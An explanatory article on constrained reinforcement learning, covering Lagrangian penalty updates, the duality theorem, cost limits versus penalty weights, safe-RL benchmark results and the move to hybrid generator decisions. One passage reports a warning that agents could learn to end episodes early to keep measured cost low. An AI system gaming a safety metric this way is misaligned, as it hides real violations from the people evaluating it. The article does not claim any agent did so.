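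2. Reverse the order: fix λ and look for the best policy. The term 25λ is the same for every policy, so the learner only has to maximise return − λ × cost. That is an ordinary reinforcement-learning task in which the reward at each step is r − λc, and PPO or any other standard algorithm can work on it. In the example, L is 100 − 25λ for policy A and 60 + 15λ for policy B.
3. Find the λ for which the best available L is lowest. Below λ = 1, policy A has the higher value, which falls as λ rises. Above 1, policy B has the higher value, which climbs. The lowest point is at λ = 1, where both equal 75, the return of the best mixture.
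4. Nobody knows the right λ in advance, so adjust it by feedback. After each round of training, measure the cost and set

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (cost − 25))

where η is a small step size. The penalty rises while the policy is over the limit and falls while it is under.

With η = 0.03 and a starting weight of zero, the example runs as follows.

| Round | λ | Best policy | Cost | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
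| 1 | 0 | A | 50 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.75 | A | 50 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 1.50 | B | 10 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 1.05 | B | 10 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.60 | A | 50 | 1.35 |
| 6 | 1.35 | B | 10 | 0.90 |
| 7 | 0.90 | A | 50 | 1.65 |
| 8 | 1.65 | B | 10 | 1.20 |
| 9 | 1.20 | B | 10 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.75 | A | 50 | 1.50 |

After round 10 the weight is back at 1.50, and rounds 3 to 10 repeat forever. In those eight rounds the learner uses A three times and B five times. A's share is therefore 0.375, which gives an average cost of 25 and an average return of 75, the same as the best mixture.

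But whichever round the designers stop at, they are left with either A or B. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) proves more generally that, under certain conditions, an agent that keeps updating λ while it acts will meet its constraints in the long run and come close to the best return. The proof gives no guarantee about the policy in use at any one moment. The paper proposes feeding λ to the policy as an extra input and continuing to adjust λ after training, so that the deployed agent keeps switching between behaviours in the right proportions.

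A neural-network policy usually changes gradually during training rather than jumping between two extremes, but it can still oscillate. Szepesvári argues that the constraint's weight, λ, should adapt faster than the policy, and that most papers do the reverse. In a simulation with one state and two actions, the policy settled at the right probability when λ adapted faster than the policy, and swung between its extremes when λ adapted more slowly. Roy and colleagues note that λ can also grow so large that it destabilises learning if the agent takes a long time to discover how to satisfy a constraint. To prevent this, they rescale the weights on the reward and the constraints so that the weights always add up to one.

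### Can designers fold the constraint into the reward?

The strongest objection is that a separate cost signal is unnecessary. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues try to find the exact conditions under which it is true. If it holds for safety, the designer of a standard task could subtract a large enough penalty from the reward for each violation, and a high return would imply safe behaviour.

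*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) supports the objection. It proves that the value found in step 3 above equals the best feasible return if rewards are bounded and at least one policy meets the limits with room to spare (Slater's condition). The result is surprising because reinforcement learning is not a convex problem, and in non-convex problems the two values can differ.

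The proof describes each policy by the share of time it spends on each combination of state and action, with later steps discounted. Return and cost are both weighted sums of these shares. For any two policies, any weighted average of their shares belongs to some third policy, whose return and cost are the same weighted average of theirs. A graph of the best return against the cost limit is therefore concave, meaning its slope never increases as the limit rises, and every point on it is optimal for some penalty weight. In the warehouse example, raising the limit from 10 to 50 raises the best return from 60 to 100, so the line between those points has a slope of 1, which is the critical weight.

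Paternain and colleagues therefore accept that weights and limits describe the same set of trade-offs, but they deny that this makes weights a good way to specify what one wants, because a weight has no simple relation to the resulting cost. In the example, a weight of 0.99 leads to a cost of 50 and a weight of 1.01 to a cost of 10. They write that choosing the weights can be as hard as solving the learning problem.

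Szepesvári goes further and calls it a fallacy to think that knowing the right weight would be enough. Once the penalty is part of the reward, the problem is an ordinary MDP, which always has a deterministic optimal policy. A learner may well return that policy, which could break the limit or leave part of the allowance unused. Szepesvári grants that algorithms built for a single reward remain useful as components, because a Lagrangian method can run one of them while it adjusts the weights. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) similarly shows that no fixed reward function can express every problem in a class that includes CMDPs, then recasts such problems as a game in which the reward changes as the policy learns.

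Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, the same four researchers who had proved the duality theorem, supply a small example of the failure. An agent moves between a base and two regions. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to base. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much as possible at the base. Tossing a coin at every step achieves this. Now try to get the same behaviour from fixed rewards, with 1 for each step at the base and some equal amount for each step in either region:

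- If a region pays less than the base, the agent returns to base at every second step and spends only half its time in the regions, when it needs two thirds.
- If a region pays more, the agent enters one and stays there for good.
- If they pay the same, every policy earns the same total, and the agent has no reason to prefer the right one.

Unequal rewards for the two regions only make the agent favour one of them.

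The duality theorem also assumes that the probabilities of moving between states are fixed. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) considers a case where these probabilities are known only within a range and the policy must meet its limit in the worst case. A gap then opens between the optimal values of the constrained problem and its dual, and it closes only when the probabilities are known exactly. The theorem is therefore least reliable when it is uncertain how well a simulator matches the real system.

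The objection is correct that a designer willing to give up some return can often get safe behaviour from a heavy penalty, as with the weight of 2 in the warehouse. But the penalised score is still not a good measure of safety, because it combines achievements and violations into one total.

### Choosing a limit or a weight

Constraints are useful in practice because designers usually know what outcome they want but rarely know what penalty weight will produce it. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed in advance and trips pay well, reckless driving may be profitable. With a constraint, the designer states an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets it.

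Ray and colleagues add that a designer cannot check before training whether a given penalty weight will achieve the required level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too severe, the agent may learn nothing. Seyde and colleagues saw something similar to the second outcome when a high penalty on force taught their Gaussian policies to do almost nothing.

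Roy and colleagues measured how hard it is to find suitable penalty weights. Their agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time. They tried seven weights for each requirement, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained a separate agent for every combination.

| Requirements in force | Training runs | Result |
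|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | All met the requirement, and many also did well at the task |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 met both requirements and did well at the task |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | None met all three and did well at the task |

The marker requirement was easy and hardly interfered with reaching the goal, so part of the drop comes from the added requirements being harder, not from there being more of them. Roy and colleagues also acknowledge that a finer or cleverer search might have found good weights. Even so, 343 training runs is a lot for a simple navigation task, and none produced a usable policy.

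Ramirez and colleagues argue that a limit is a public claim that anyone can check, and that relaxing it visibly changes the problem. Lowering a penalty weight also relaxes the requirement, but it looks like routine tuning. This difference matters for accountability if a regulator or customer has to judge the result.

Limits can be hard to choose too. Roy and colleagues mention a group that set its limits based on the typical costs of an agent trained without constraints on MuJoCo tasks. Such a limit reflects the agent's usual behaviour, which may have little to do with how much harm is acceptable. Roy and colleagues prefer costs that are 1 when a behaviour occurs and 0 when it doesn't, because people can then understand the limit as a share of time, such as 1%. Even a clear limit has to be judged by what it counts, since a limit of 25 would allow 25 steps in a puddle or 25 collisions with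 a person.

Critics of constrained learning also object that a designer can write a bad cost function as easily as a bad reward function, so constraints only move the problem of specifying what one wants from the reward to the cost. Ray and colleagues accept that constraints don't remove this problem, but conjecture that separate costs would at least be easier to reuse, since a rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is building.

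### Average limits and stricter ones

A CMDP limits an average cost, but many safety rules do not concern averages. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven formulations of four broad types. An expected-cost constraint limits the average total cost. A chance constraint limits the probability of a bad outcome. An almost-sure constraint requires the total cost to stay within its limit with probability 1, and a per-step constraint applies to each time step separately. Each type has variants. For example, the chance constraint in Wachi, Shen and Sui's survey limits the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, while a version in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) limits the probability that the total cost is too high.

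The table applies the four types to the warehouse robot, assuming that policy A causes exactly 50 incidents in every shift and policy B exactly 10.

| Type of constraint | Requirement | A | B | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | Average of at most 25 incidents per shift | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Chance | At most 25 incidents in at least 95% of shifts | Fails | Passes | Fails (62.5% of shifts) |
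| Almost sure | At most 25 incidents in every shift | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Per step | No incident at any step | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Policy B stays well within the average limit but still drives too fast near people ten times a shift. If the rule is that the robot must never drive too fast near people, B breaks it just as A does. According to Tomilin and colleagues, experiments most commonly use the expected-cost form. A policy that a paper calls safe may therefore break its safety rule in every episode.

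A low enough limit on expected cost can serve as a stricter limit on the probability of any violation. Wachi and colleagues use the fact that the probability of at least one unsafe step is never greater than the expected number of unsafe steps. Keeping the expected number at or below 0.05 therefore guarantees that at least 95% of episodes have no violation. A limit of 25 gives no such guarantee, because a probability can never exceed 1.

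Setting the limit to zero turns it into a hard constraint, a rule that the agent may never break. Costs are never negative, so their average can be zero only if violations have probability zero. No policy can have a cost below this limit, so Slater's condition fails and the duality theorem no longer applies. In the Lagrangian update, the term cost − 0 is never negative, so λ can rise but never fall. Gu and colleagues warn that such strict limits may lead to poor returns.

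A state can also satisfy a per-step rule when a later violation is already unavoidable. A car that travels at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If it is 30 metres from a wall, it hasn't hit anything yet, but no action can prevent a crash. Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness*, explain that an agent can stay safe indefinitely only from a subset of the permitted states, called an invariant set, and that the learner has to find this set as well as a good policy. The same problem arises with generators that take hours to start.

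## Does adding a cost signal to the same simulators close the gap?

A physics engine already tracks a robot's speed, height and collisions, so adding a cost signal to a simulated task takes little work. Researchers have published several suites of tasks with safety rules. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) placed agents in small two-dimensional grids. OpenAI's Safety Gym (2019) used MuJoCo robots that had to reach targets without touching hazards. In 2022, safe-control-gym added constraints to control problems that included the cart-pole. Safety-Gymnasium (2023) extended Safety Gym and also put speed limits on the MuJoCo locomotion robots. Tomilin and colleagues call Safety-Gymnasium the most widely used benchmark for safe reinforcement learning with continuous control.

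Newer physics-based suites that add a cost signal record violations separately from the return, so a high return no longer obscures them. How well the results measure safety still depends on which rules trigger a cost and how much cost the designers allow.

### How a speed limit changes a running task

The simplest addition is a speed limit. At each step, the environment compares the robot's speed v with a limit τ and returns

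cost = 1 if v > τ, otherwise 0

Adding a cost signal leaves the robot, its motors and its reward for running fast unchanged. The agent is still rewarded for approaching the speed limit but now incurs a cost for crossing it, and two policies with equal returns can have very different costs.

In the CRAX benchmark, Tomilin and colleagues base the speed limit on the speed an agent with the same body reaches when trained without constraints. The limit is 100% of that speed at the first difficulty level, 75% at the second and 50% at the third. For Humanoid, the limits are 1.41, 1.06 and 0.71 metres per second.

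A limit chosen this way forces every robot to give up some speed at the harder levels, which is useful for comparing algorithms. But the limit is based on how fast the robot can move, whereas a safety engineer would start from the harm a collision causes at a given speed. If better training made the humanoid faster, the same procedure would give it a higher speed limit.

Tomilin and colleagues also used PPO-Lagrangian to train an ant under a speed limit of 2.62 metres per second in both CRAX and Safety-Gymnasium. In both suites, the ant's return settled near 3,000 and its cost oscillated around 25, the maximum the task allowed.

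### Seven safe algorithms on eight tasks

CRAX runs MuJoCo simulations on a graphics processor, which can handle thousands of copies of a task at once. At its peak it was 25 to 180 times faster than Safety-Gymnasium. Tomilin and colleagues therefore finished an unusually large comparison in two weeks on one processor. They estimate that the same work would have taken nearly a year on Safety-Gymnasium.

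| Task | Robot in the comparison | Aim | What incurs a cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Point (a simple rolling robot) | Reach a series of targets | Touching or entering hazards |
| Circle | Point | Circle a fixed point | Leaving the permitted area or entering hazards |
| Push | Point | Push a block to a target | Touching or entering hazards |
| Reach | Reacher (a two-link arm) | Reach a target | Passing the arm over hazards |
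| Velocity | Humanoid | Move forward | Exceeding the speed limit |
| Height | Humanoid | Move forward | Rising above a set height |
| Pathway | Walker2d | Move forward | Stepping in hazards, or falling |
| Lift | Spider (six legs) | Move forward | Putting restricted feet on the floor |

The tasks get harder from level 1 to level 3. In Height, for example, the limit for the humanoid's centre of mass drops from 1.30 to 1.00 metres. In Lift, the spider has to keep two, then three, then four of its feet off the floor.

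Tomilin and colleagues trained seven safe algorithms, along with plain PPO, which ignores cost, on eight tasks at three levels each. They repeated each run of 500 million steps with ten random seeds. They report averages over 128 evaluation episodes, although an appendix describes the scores as totals from training episodes. An algorithm is safe on a task at a given level if its average cost is below 25, and it wins if it has the highest return among the algorithms that meet this limit, so there are 24 possible wins.

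| Algorithm | How it handles cost | Wins | Share of results that were safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | Raises a penalty while cost is over the limit | 8 | 71% |
| FOCOPS | Bounds cost while making small changes to the policy | 6 | 83% |
| CRPO | Improves reward when under the limit, reduces cost when over it | 3 | 58% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Adjusts the penalty weight λ | 2 | 96% |
| PPO | Ignores it | 2 | 12% |
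| PPOPID | Adjusts λ with a controller that reacts faster | 1 | 79% |
| PPOCost | Subtracts cost from the reward at a fixed weight | 1 | 50% |
| PPOSauté | Adds the remaining allowance to the observation | 1 | 25% |

P3O has the most wins, but it exceeded the limit in seven of its 24 results, each time slightly, with costs between 25.2 and 29.0. PPO-Lagrangian's only failure was a cost of 25.3. Plain PPO, by contrast, reached a cost of 1,245 on the second level of Velocity. The percentages in the table do not reflect how far each result exceeded the limit.

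Some methods also lose because they barely exceed the cost limit. On the first level of Goal, FOCOPS had the highest return, 37.2, but its cost was 25.1, so the win went to PPO-Lagrangian, with a return of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9. Even with ten seeds, the uncertainty on this task is about 5% of the average score, or more than one unit of cost, so a difference of 0.2 means very little.

PPO's two wins came on tasks where its cost happened to stay under the limit of 25. On the first level of Height, PPO had a return of 5,230 and a cost of 20.2, while PPO-Lagrangian had a return of 2,793 and a cost of 6.4. PPO-Lagrangian's safety mechanism reduced the return by almost half, even though PPO met the limit without one.

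Ranking first among the safe algorithms can also mean very little. On the third level of Lift, P3O ranked first with a return of 0.1, while PPO-Lagrangian, PPOPID, FOCOPS and CRPO all scored 0.0. PPO earned 15.6, at a cost of 135.9. The safe algorithms rarely touched the floor with a forbidden foot, but they didn't perform the task either, so an operator who needed it done would reject them all.

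The ranking also depends on tuning. One setting in PPO caps how much the policy can change in each update. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered it from 0.3 to 0.1 on the first level of Push, PPO-Lagrangian's return rose from 25 to 81 and its cost stayed just under the limit. FOCOPS earned about 50 in the same set of tests. They used only three seeds, but the improvement is large enough to suggest that PPO-Lagrangian can do better than its two wins indicate.

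Three seeds are usually too few. Tomilin and colleagues ran every algorithm with 20 seeds on the first level of each task and measured how uncertainty shrank as they added runs. On average, the 95% confidence interval was about ±90% of the score with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. On two tasks, the first three runs happened to agree, which made the result look more certain than it was.

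In all these tests, the agent received a list of numbers. For the point robot, these included simulated lidar readings that gave the distance to nearby hazards. Tomilin and colleagues also tested PPO and three of the safe algorithms on small camera images. On five of the eight tasks, no algorithm, including PPO, learned a useful policy from images. On the other three (Goal, Push and Circle), every algorithm earned less reward than it had with numerical input and had more trouble staying within the limit. Good results with numerical input are therefore weak evidence that an algorithm would work on a robot that has to recognise hazards by sight.

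Tomilin and colleagues also tested whether a policy trained without constraints is a good starting point for safe training. They trained PPO on the hardest levels without regard to cost, then switched to a safe algorithm for the second half of training. On Pathway, this worked better than safe training from the start, which had produced overly cautious policies. On Goal, it made no improvement. On Reach, every safe algorithm except FOCOPS finished above the cost limit. A policy trained without a constraint can be hard to correct, so a high score on a standard task doesn't necessarily help with later safe training.

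### Choosing the cost limit

CRAX limits total cost to 25 per episode on every task, the same figure as Safety-Gymnasium, but its episodes last from 200 steps in Reach to 2,000 in Push, Pathway and Velocity. The limit therefore allows an average cost of 0.125 per step in Reach and 0.0125 in the longest tasks, where it is ten times stricter.

Tomilin and colleagues tried limits of 15 and 35 with PPO-Lagrangian, which adapted to both. Lowering the limit by 10 reduced the return by much more than raising it by 10 increased it. The concave trade-off curve from the theory of constrained problems predicts this pattern.

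Some researchers set different cost limits for different tasks. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) used a limit of 5 for three running tasks, 20 for Goal, 35 for Push and 40 for Button. In Button, the robot has to press the right button while avoiding obstacles, some of which move. In these Safety-Gymnasium tasks, each collision or step over the speed limit adds 1 to the cost. They then repeated the experiment with a limit of 20 for every task. The table shows the results for PPO-Lagrangian.

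| Task | Task's own limit | Return at that limit | Return at a limit of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 2,619 | 2,803 |
| Walker2d | 5 | 3,057 | 3,075 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5,876 | 6,248 |
| Goal | 20 | 23.50 | 23.50 |
| Push | 35 | 4.77 | 1.81 |
| Button | 40 | 8.96 | 2.62 |

PPO-Lagrangian kept 38% of its return on Push and 29% on Button, so Li and colleagues exaggerate in its case when they describe returns on these tasks as falling to near zero. The fall is still steep, and none of the four algorithms they tested scored above 1.90 on Push or 2.62 on Button. On the running tasks, loosening the limit fourfold raised returns by at most 7%.

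They conclude that a uniform limit is uninformative because it is too loose to matter on easy tasks and too tight to satisfy on hard ones. That is a good reason to vary the limit when comparing algorithms, but raising it for harder tasks makes a poor safety standard. The robot is allowed twice as many collisions on Button as on Goal only because Button is harder, even though a collision does the same damage in both.

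Papers also differ in how strictly they apply their chosen limit. Li and colleagues treat PPO-Lagrangian as satisfying its constraints, although its average cost was 20.70 on Goal and 36.17 on Push. Both results would count as unsafe under the rule in CRAX.

Some safety rules don't fit a total at all. Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a budget suits things like fuel, where using some now leaves less for later. It is a poor fit for the force on a walker's joints, because ten gentle steps don't make one damaging step acceptable. In their method, a violation of size c at any step gives a factor

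α = e^(−kc)

where k sets the severity. The learner multiplies the reward at that step, and all the reward that follows, by α. With k = 0.1, a violation of size 1 makes everything from that step onwards worth about 10% less.

This is a milder form of termination. The penalty grows with the size of the violation, and the episode can continue afterward. But the method neither guarantees that any single action is safe nor enforces a limit on the total cost. Milosevic and colleagues prove that the total cost can grow without bound while the quantity their method constrains stays the same.

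### Setting the limit to zero

An allowance makes sense for wear or battery use, but Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue in *SB-TRPO* that it does not make sense for a robot that could hit someone. They gave ten established safe algorithms a cost limit of zero and trained them on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, for 20 million steps with five seeds. They measured the share of episodes with no violations, alongside the usual averages. The table shows some results for the point robot on the hardest version of Goal, including those for their own algorithm, SB-TRPO.

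| Algorithm | Episodes without a violation | Average return | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 15% | 7.2 | 110 |
| FOCOPS | 34% | 6.5 | 88 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 47% | 2.8 | 42 |
| SB-TRPO | 68% | 2.4 | 18 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 79% | 0.11 | 17 |
| CPO | 86% | −1.5 | 9.3 |
| C-TRPO | 88% | −2.5 | 8.7 |

Safer algorithms achieved less. This task rewards the robot for getting closer to the target, with a bonus for reaching it, so a negative return means the robot moved away on balance. Even then, more than one in ten episodes included a violation.

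The table also shows that an average cost below the limit can hide episodes far above it. TRPO-Lagrangian's average cost of 17 would pass the usual limit of 25, but 79% of its episodes had no cost, so the other 21% must have had an average cost of about 17 ÷ 0.21 = 81. Li and colleagues give a likely reason: a robot that has just hit an obstacle is still next to it, so one collision often leads to more.

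Wagner and colleagues observe that when the cost limit is zero, the penalty weight in a Lagrangian method can never fall, so the outcome depends heavily on the starting weight. The policy remains unsafe if that weight is too small and becomes permanently overcautious if it is too large.

Constrained policy optimization (CPO) fails for a different reason. At each update, it searches for the best policy that meets the cost limit and differs only slightly from the current one. If no such policy exists, it reduces cost as fast as possible and ignores reward. In a two-state example from Wagner and colleagues, the agent can move from the first state to a second, where one action earns a reward safely and the other can cause harm. An untrained agent sometimes picks the harmful action, so visiting the second state looks dangerous, and CPO can never raise the probability of going there above its initial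 value. The agent becomes safe by avoiding the second state, although it could have earned the reward there safely.

SB-TRPO avoids this by requiring each update to achieve only 75% of the largest cost reduction available, which leaves it free to improve the return as well. In the two-state example, the agent can then learn the safe action instead of avoiding the state where it needs that action. Wagner and colleagues prove that, in problems with finitely many states and actions, an idealised version of the method reaches the lowest possible cost and the best return available at that cost.

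SB-TRPO still violated the constraint in about a third of its episodes on Goal. It did much better on easier tasks, with no violations in 99% of episodes when a simulated car drove in a circle and in 100% when a hopper had to obey a speed limit. CPO matched it on the hopper, with a return of 880 to SB-TRPO's 860. Agents can therefore meet a zero-tolerance standard on some of these tasks, and the speed limit on a standard MuJoCo robot is one of the easier rules to satisfy.

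Wagner and colleagues also raised the limit to 15 for the established algorithms. On the easier tasks, the algorithms used the extra allowance and became much less safe, while their returns barely improved. On the harder tasks, returns rose modestly and safety clearly suffered. Wagner and colleagues recommend adding separate safeguards to the learned policy for systems in real use.

### Violations during training

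The score of a finished policy leaves out everything the robot did while learning. This is harmless in a simulator, and Wagner and colleagues assume training happens in one or in some other controlled setting, but it matters a great deal if the robot has to learn in a building with people in it.

Tomilin and colleagues measured how far four of their algorithms exceeded the cost limit, averaged over all of training. P3O, the algorithm with the most wins, generally had the largest excess. On the first level of Velocity, its average excess was more than 25, which is larger than the limit itself. PPO-Lagrangian and PPOPID also broke the limit on this task during training, though all three met it by the end. FOCOPS never broke the limit there, but it barely learned to walk.

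An average excess doesn't distinguish between many brief violations and one long one. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) proposes a measure that does, called expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC).

1. For each episode, find the longest unbroken run of steps with a cost, and divide it by the length of the episode.
2. Take the largest of these values from each batch of episodes that the agent collects before an update.
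3. Average the results over one third of training. The published figures use only the worst 10% of batches.

Suppose two 100-step episodes each contain 20 violations and have the same total cost. In the first, the robot stays inside a hazard for 20 steps in a row, which gives a value of 0.20. In the second, it touches the edge of a hazard 20 separate times, which gives 0.01.

Dividing by episode length matters most for robots that can fall. A hopper that exceeds the speed limit at every step and falls at step 20, ending the episode, would have a cost of 20, which is under a limit of 25. Its EMCC value would be 1, the worst possible.

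Eckel and colleagues found a less extreme case on Safety-Gymnasium's hopper task. Early in training, TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower cost per episode than SAC-LB, a version of SAC with a safety constraint, but its episodes were also much shorter. TRPO-Lagrangian's EMCC was higher, at 0.85 against 0.76 for SAC-LB. They warn that agents might learn to end episodes early to keep their cost down. The experiment doesn't show that any agent learned this, since a hopper early in training falls over anyway.

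The comparison reversed in the final third of training, when TRPO-Lagrangian's EMCC was 0.24 and SAC-LB's was 0.90. Over the whole of training, TRPO-Lagrangian's cost averaged 0.17 per step and SAC-LB's averaged 0.73. The low early cost was therefore misleading about the first phase, but it correctly indicated which algorithm was safer overall. A designer can also remove the incentive to fall by assigning a cost to falling, as CRAX does in its Pathway task.

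EMCC can also be low when a policy exceeds its cost limit. Eckel and colleagues built a simple task with a forbidden circular area, and TRPO-Lagrangian learned to go straight through it. Because it crossed quickly, its EMCC fell to 0.22, the lowest of the five algorithms in the later part of training, but its final cost was 9.39, nearly twice the limit of 5. The researchers therefore recommend reading EMCC together with the cost curve.

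Batch size also affects the comparison. TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO collected 10 or 20 episodes per batch, while the three SAC-based algorithms collected one. EMCC puts the first two at a disadvantage because the worst of 20 episodes will usually be worse than a single episode. With only three seeds per result, small differences in EMCC are weak evidence about which algorithm explores more safely.

### A constrained CartPole and Walker

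*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) places a goal at the physical limits of the CartPole system, which creates a conflict between reward and constraint that the standard version lacks. The agent has to leave its balanced position and reach the goal without breaking a constraint. It moves the cart with a continuous force instead of choosing between two fixed pushes. The paper also adds constraints to the MuJoCo walker, which has 17 observation variables and is controlled by six torques.

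Their method, Dyna-SAuR, trains a policy to earn reward and a separate safety filter to check each action before the robot carries it out. If the filter rejects an action, it substitutes the nearest one that it accepts. On CartPole, where forces range from −1 to 1, the filter outputs one number u between −1 and 1:

- If u is positive, the force must be at least 2u − 1.
- If u is negative, the force must be at most 1 − 2|u|.

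With u = 0.8, the force must be at least 0.6, so if the policy outputs 0.2, the cart receives 0.6. With u = 0.1, any force above −0.8 passes, so the policy is almost unconstrained. The filter's training includes a small penalty on the size of u, which discourages unnecessary interference.

The filter learns inside a model of the environment, so its mistakes during training cause no damage. The model is a set of neural networks trained on past experience. The method treats the model as unreliable wherever the networks' predictions disagree, and the filter learns to avoid those regions as well as failures. The policy then gathers new experience with the filter active. This experience makes the model reliable over a larger region, so the next filter can allow more actions.

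Eisele and colleagues compared Dyna-SAuR with PPO-Lagrangian and two other methods on CartPole and a walker task, using ten seeds. Dyna-SAuR had at most one failure per seed during training on CartPole, and at least 100 times fewer failures than any other method on both tasks. It earned the highest return of the safe methods on CartPole and about the same return as PPO-Lagrangian on the walker, so it did not avoid failures by doing nothing.

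Dyna-SAuR started with an advantage, because it needs an initial set of recorded experience and any failures in collecting that data do not count towards its total. PPO-Lagrangian and one of the other methods cannot learn directly from such data, so they received an equal amount of practice before the count began. The filter also depends on the model's accuracy. On the walker, the return was strong early but then stagnated, which Eisele and colleagues take as a sign that the method struggles to extend its reliable region when there are many variables.

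The experiment makes a good case for adapting old tasks. CartPole has only four state variables, so Eisele and colleagues could plot the cart's position against the pole's angle and watch the reliable region spread from the initial data towards the goal. They also tested parts of the method by removing them one at a time. When they replaced the single number u with an earlier, less compact way of describing the permitted forces, the method no longer learned a reliable filter. When they stopped giving the filter extra practice from situations where it had failed, failures increased. The method also worked on the walker, which has a larger body and contact forces, although less well.

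### What the adapted suites still leave out

These suites test whether an algorithm can pursue a reward while keeping to a separate rule. Unlike the standard tasks, they reveal when an algorithm ignores the rule, as PPO does with its cost of 1,245, or obeys it by giving up on the task. They can also show what happens during training and under a cost limit of zero, if researchers measure it.

The modified simulators normally provide a correct cost signal, but outside a simulator somebody has to supply one. Li and colleagues studied agents that have to infer the rule from comparisons between episodes and labels that mark each episode as safe or unsafe. With a standard inference method, the agent on the Goal task satisfied the rule it had learned, but its true cost was 26.97 against a limit of 20. The method had underestimated the costs of the rare episodes where they were very high. Their own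 method gives unsafe episodes a higher estimated cost, which brought the true cost down to 18.50 with almost the same return. The simulator generated these comparisons and labels from its true costs, so they were more consistent than real people's judgements would be.

The rules cover a narrow range. Every rule in CRAX depends on where the robot's body is, how fast it moves or what it touches. Milosevic and colleagues use a simulated humanoid with 90 muscles, whose rules also cover joint torque and muscle use, but these still limit only the physical movement of one body.

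The actions have hardly changed from the standard MuJoCo tasks. Every robot in CRAX takes a list of between two and 17 continuous numbers. The simulator still carries out any combination within range, but returns a cost afterwards if the result breaks a rule. Dyna-SAuR can correct an action before it is carried out, but it does so by moving the action along a continuous scale. None of these robots has to decide whether to start a machine and how hard to run it, or make several outputs add up to a required total.

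## What are mixed discrete-continuous decisions, and why do the standard tasks not contain them?

A hybrid action combines a discrete choice, such as starting a generator, with a continuous one, such as setting its output. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Hybrid Action Spaces* (Yan, 2026) gives other examples. A hybrid car switches between electric and engine-assisted driving and divides the power between its engine and motors. A steel plant starts and stops its oxygen equipment and sets the output. An assembly robot selects coarse or fine movement and then a velocity.

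### How the discrete and continuous parts fit together

Masson, Ranchod and Konidaris (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning with Parameterized Actions*, defined the structure that most later algorithms for hybrid actions use. The agent has a finite set of discrete actions, and each action a has its own set Xₐ of permitted parameters. A complete action is a pair (a, x), and the set of all actions is

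A = ⋃ₐ { (a, x) : x ∈ Xₐ }

A soccer robot, for example, can kick the ball to a position with some force, or run at some velocity. The force parameter applies only to kicking. A decision problem with such actions is a parameterised-action Markov decision process (PAMDP).

In other problems, any discrete choice can be combined with any continuous one. *Discrete and Continuous Action Representation for Practical RL in Video Games* (Delalleau, Peter and colleagues, 2020) describes a car with continuous steering and acceleration and an on/off hand brake. If D is the set of discrete options and C the set of continuous ones, the set of all actions is D × C. The agent can choose the two parts independently, but their effects interact, since a turn that is safe with the brake off may spin the car with it on.

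A mixed-integer decision has constraints that tie the parts together. For a group of generators, let uᵢ be 1 if generator i is on and 0 if it is off, and let pᵢ be its output. Then

uᵢ × minimumᵢ ≤ pᵢ ≤ uᵢ × maximumᵢ for every generator

p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ = demand

The first line forces a generator's output to zero when it is off. The second makes each generator's permitted output depend on all the others.

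Formally, this is also a parameterised action, with one discrete action for each pattern of switches. But 20 generators have more than a million patterns, and many of them cannot meet the demand at any output. The permitted outputs also change with demand, whereas Masson and colleagues' sets Xₐ are fixed. Yan's more general definition requires each set of continuous actions to have nonzero volume. A set of outputs that must add up to an exact total has zero volume, so a designer would first have to calculate one output from the rest.

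In CartPole, the agent chooses between two pushes of fixed force, so it never decides how hard to push. In HalfCheetah, the agent sets six torques but has nothing to switch on or off, and no rule connects one torque to another. Neither task poses a hybrid decision, even if we describe CartPole as a PAMDP whose actions have no parameters and HalfCheetah as a PAMDP with a single discrete action. A HalfCheetah policy that uses only full torque in either direction makes a discrete choice with no continuous part.

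Benchmarks kept discrete and continuous actions apart partly because of the algorithms they were used to compare. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2018) point out in *Parametrized Deep Q-Networks Learning* that most deep reinforcement learning methods at the time required either a finite set of actions, as in Go and Atari games, or continuous actions, as in MuJoCo. A network that estimates a separate value for each action cannot list infinitely many torques, and a Gaussian policy has no natural way to represent an on/off choice.

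### Two generators and a demand of 45 megawatts

Suppose two generators must together supply exactly 45 megawatts (MW) for one hour.

- Unit A produces either nothing or 60 to 100 MW. It costs 400 when it is on, plus 20 per megawatt-hour.
- Unit B produces either nothing or 10 to 50 MW, at 40 per megawatt-hour.

With only two units, one can check every pattern of switches.

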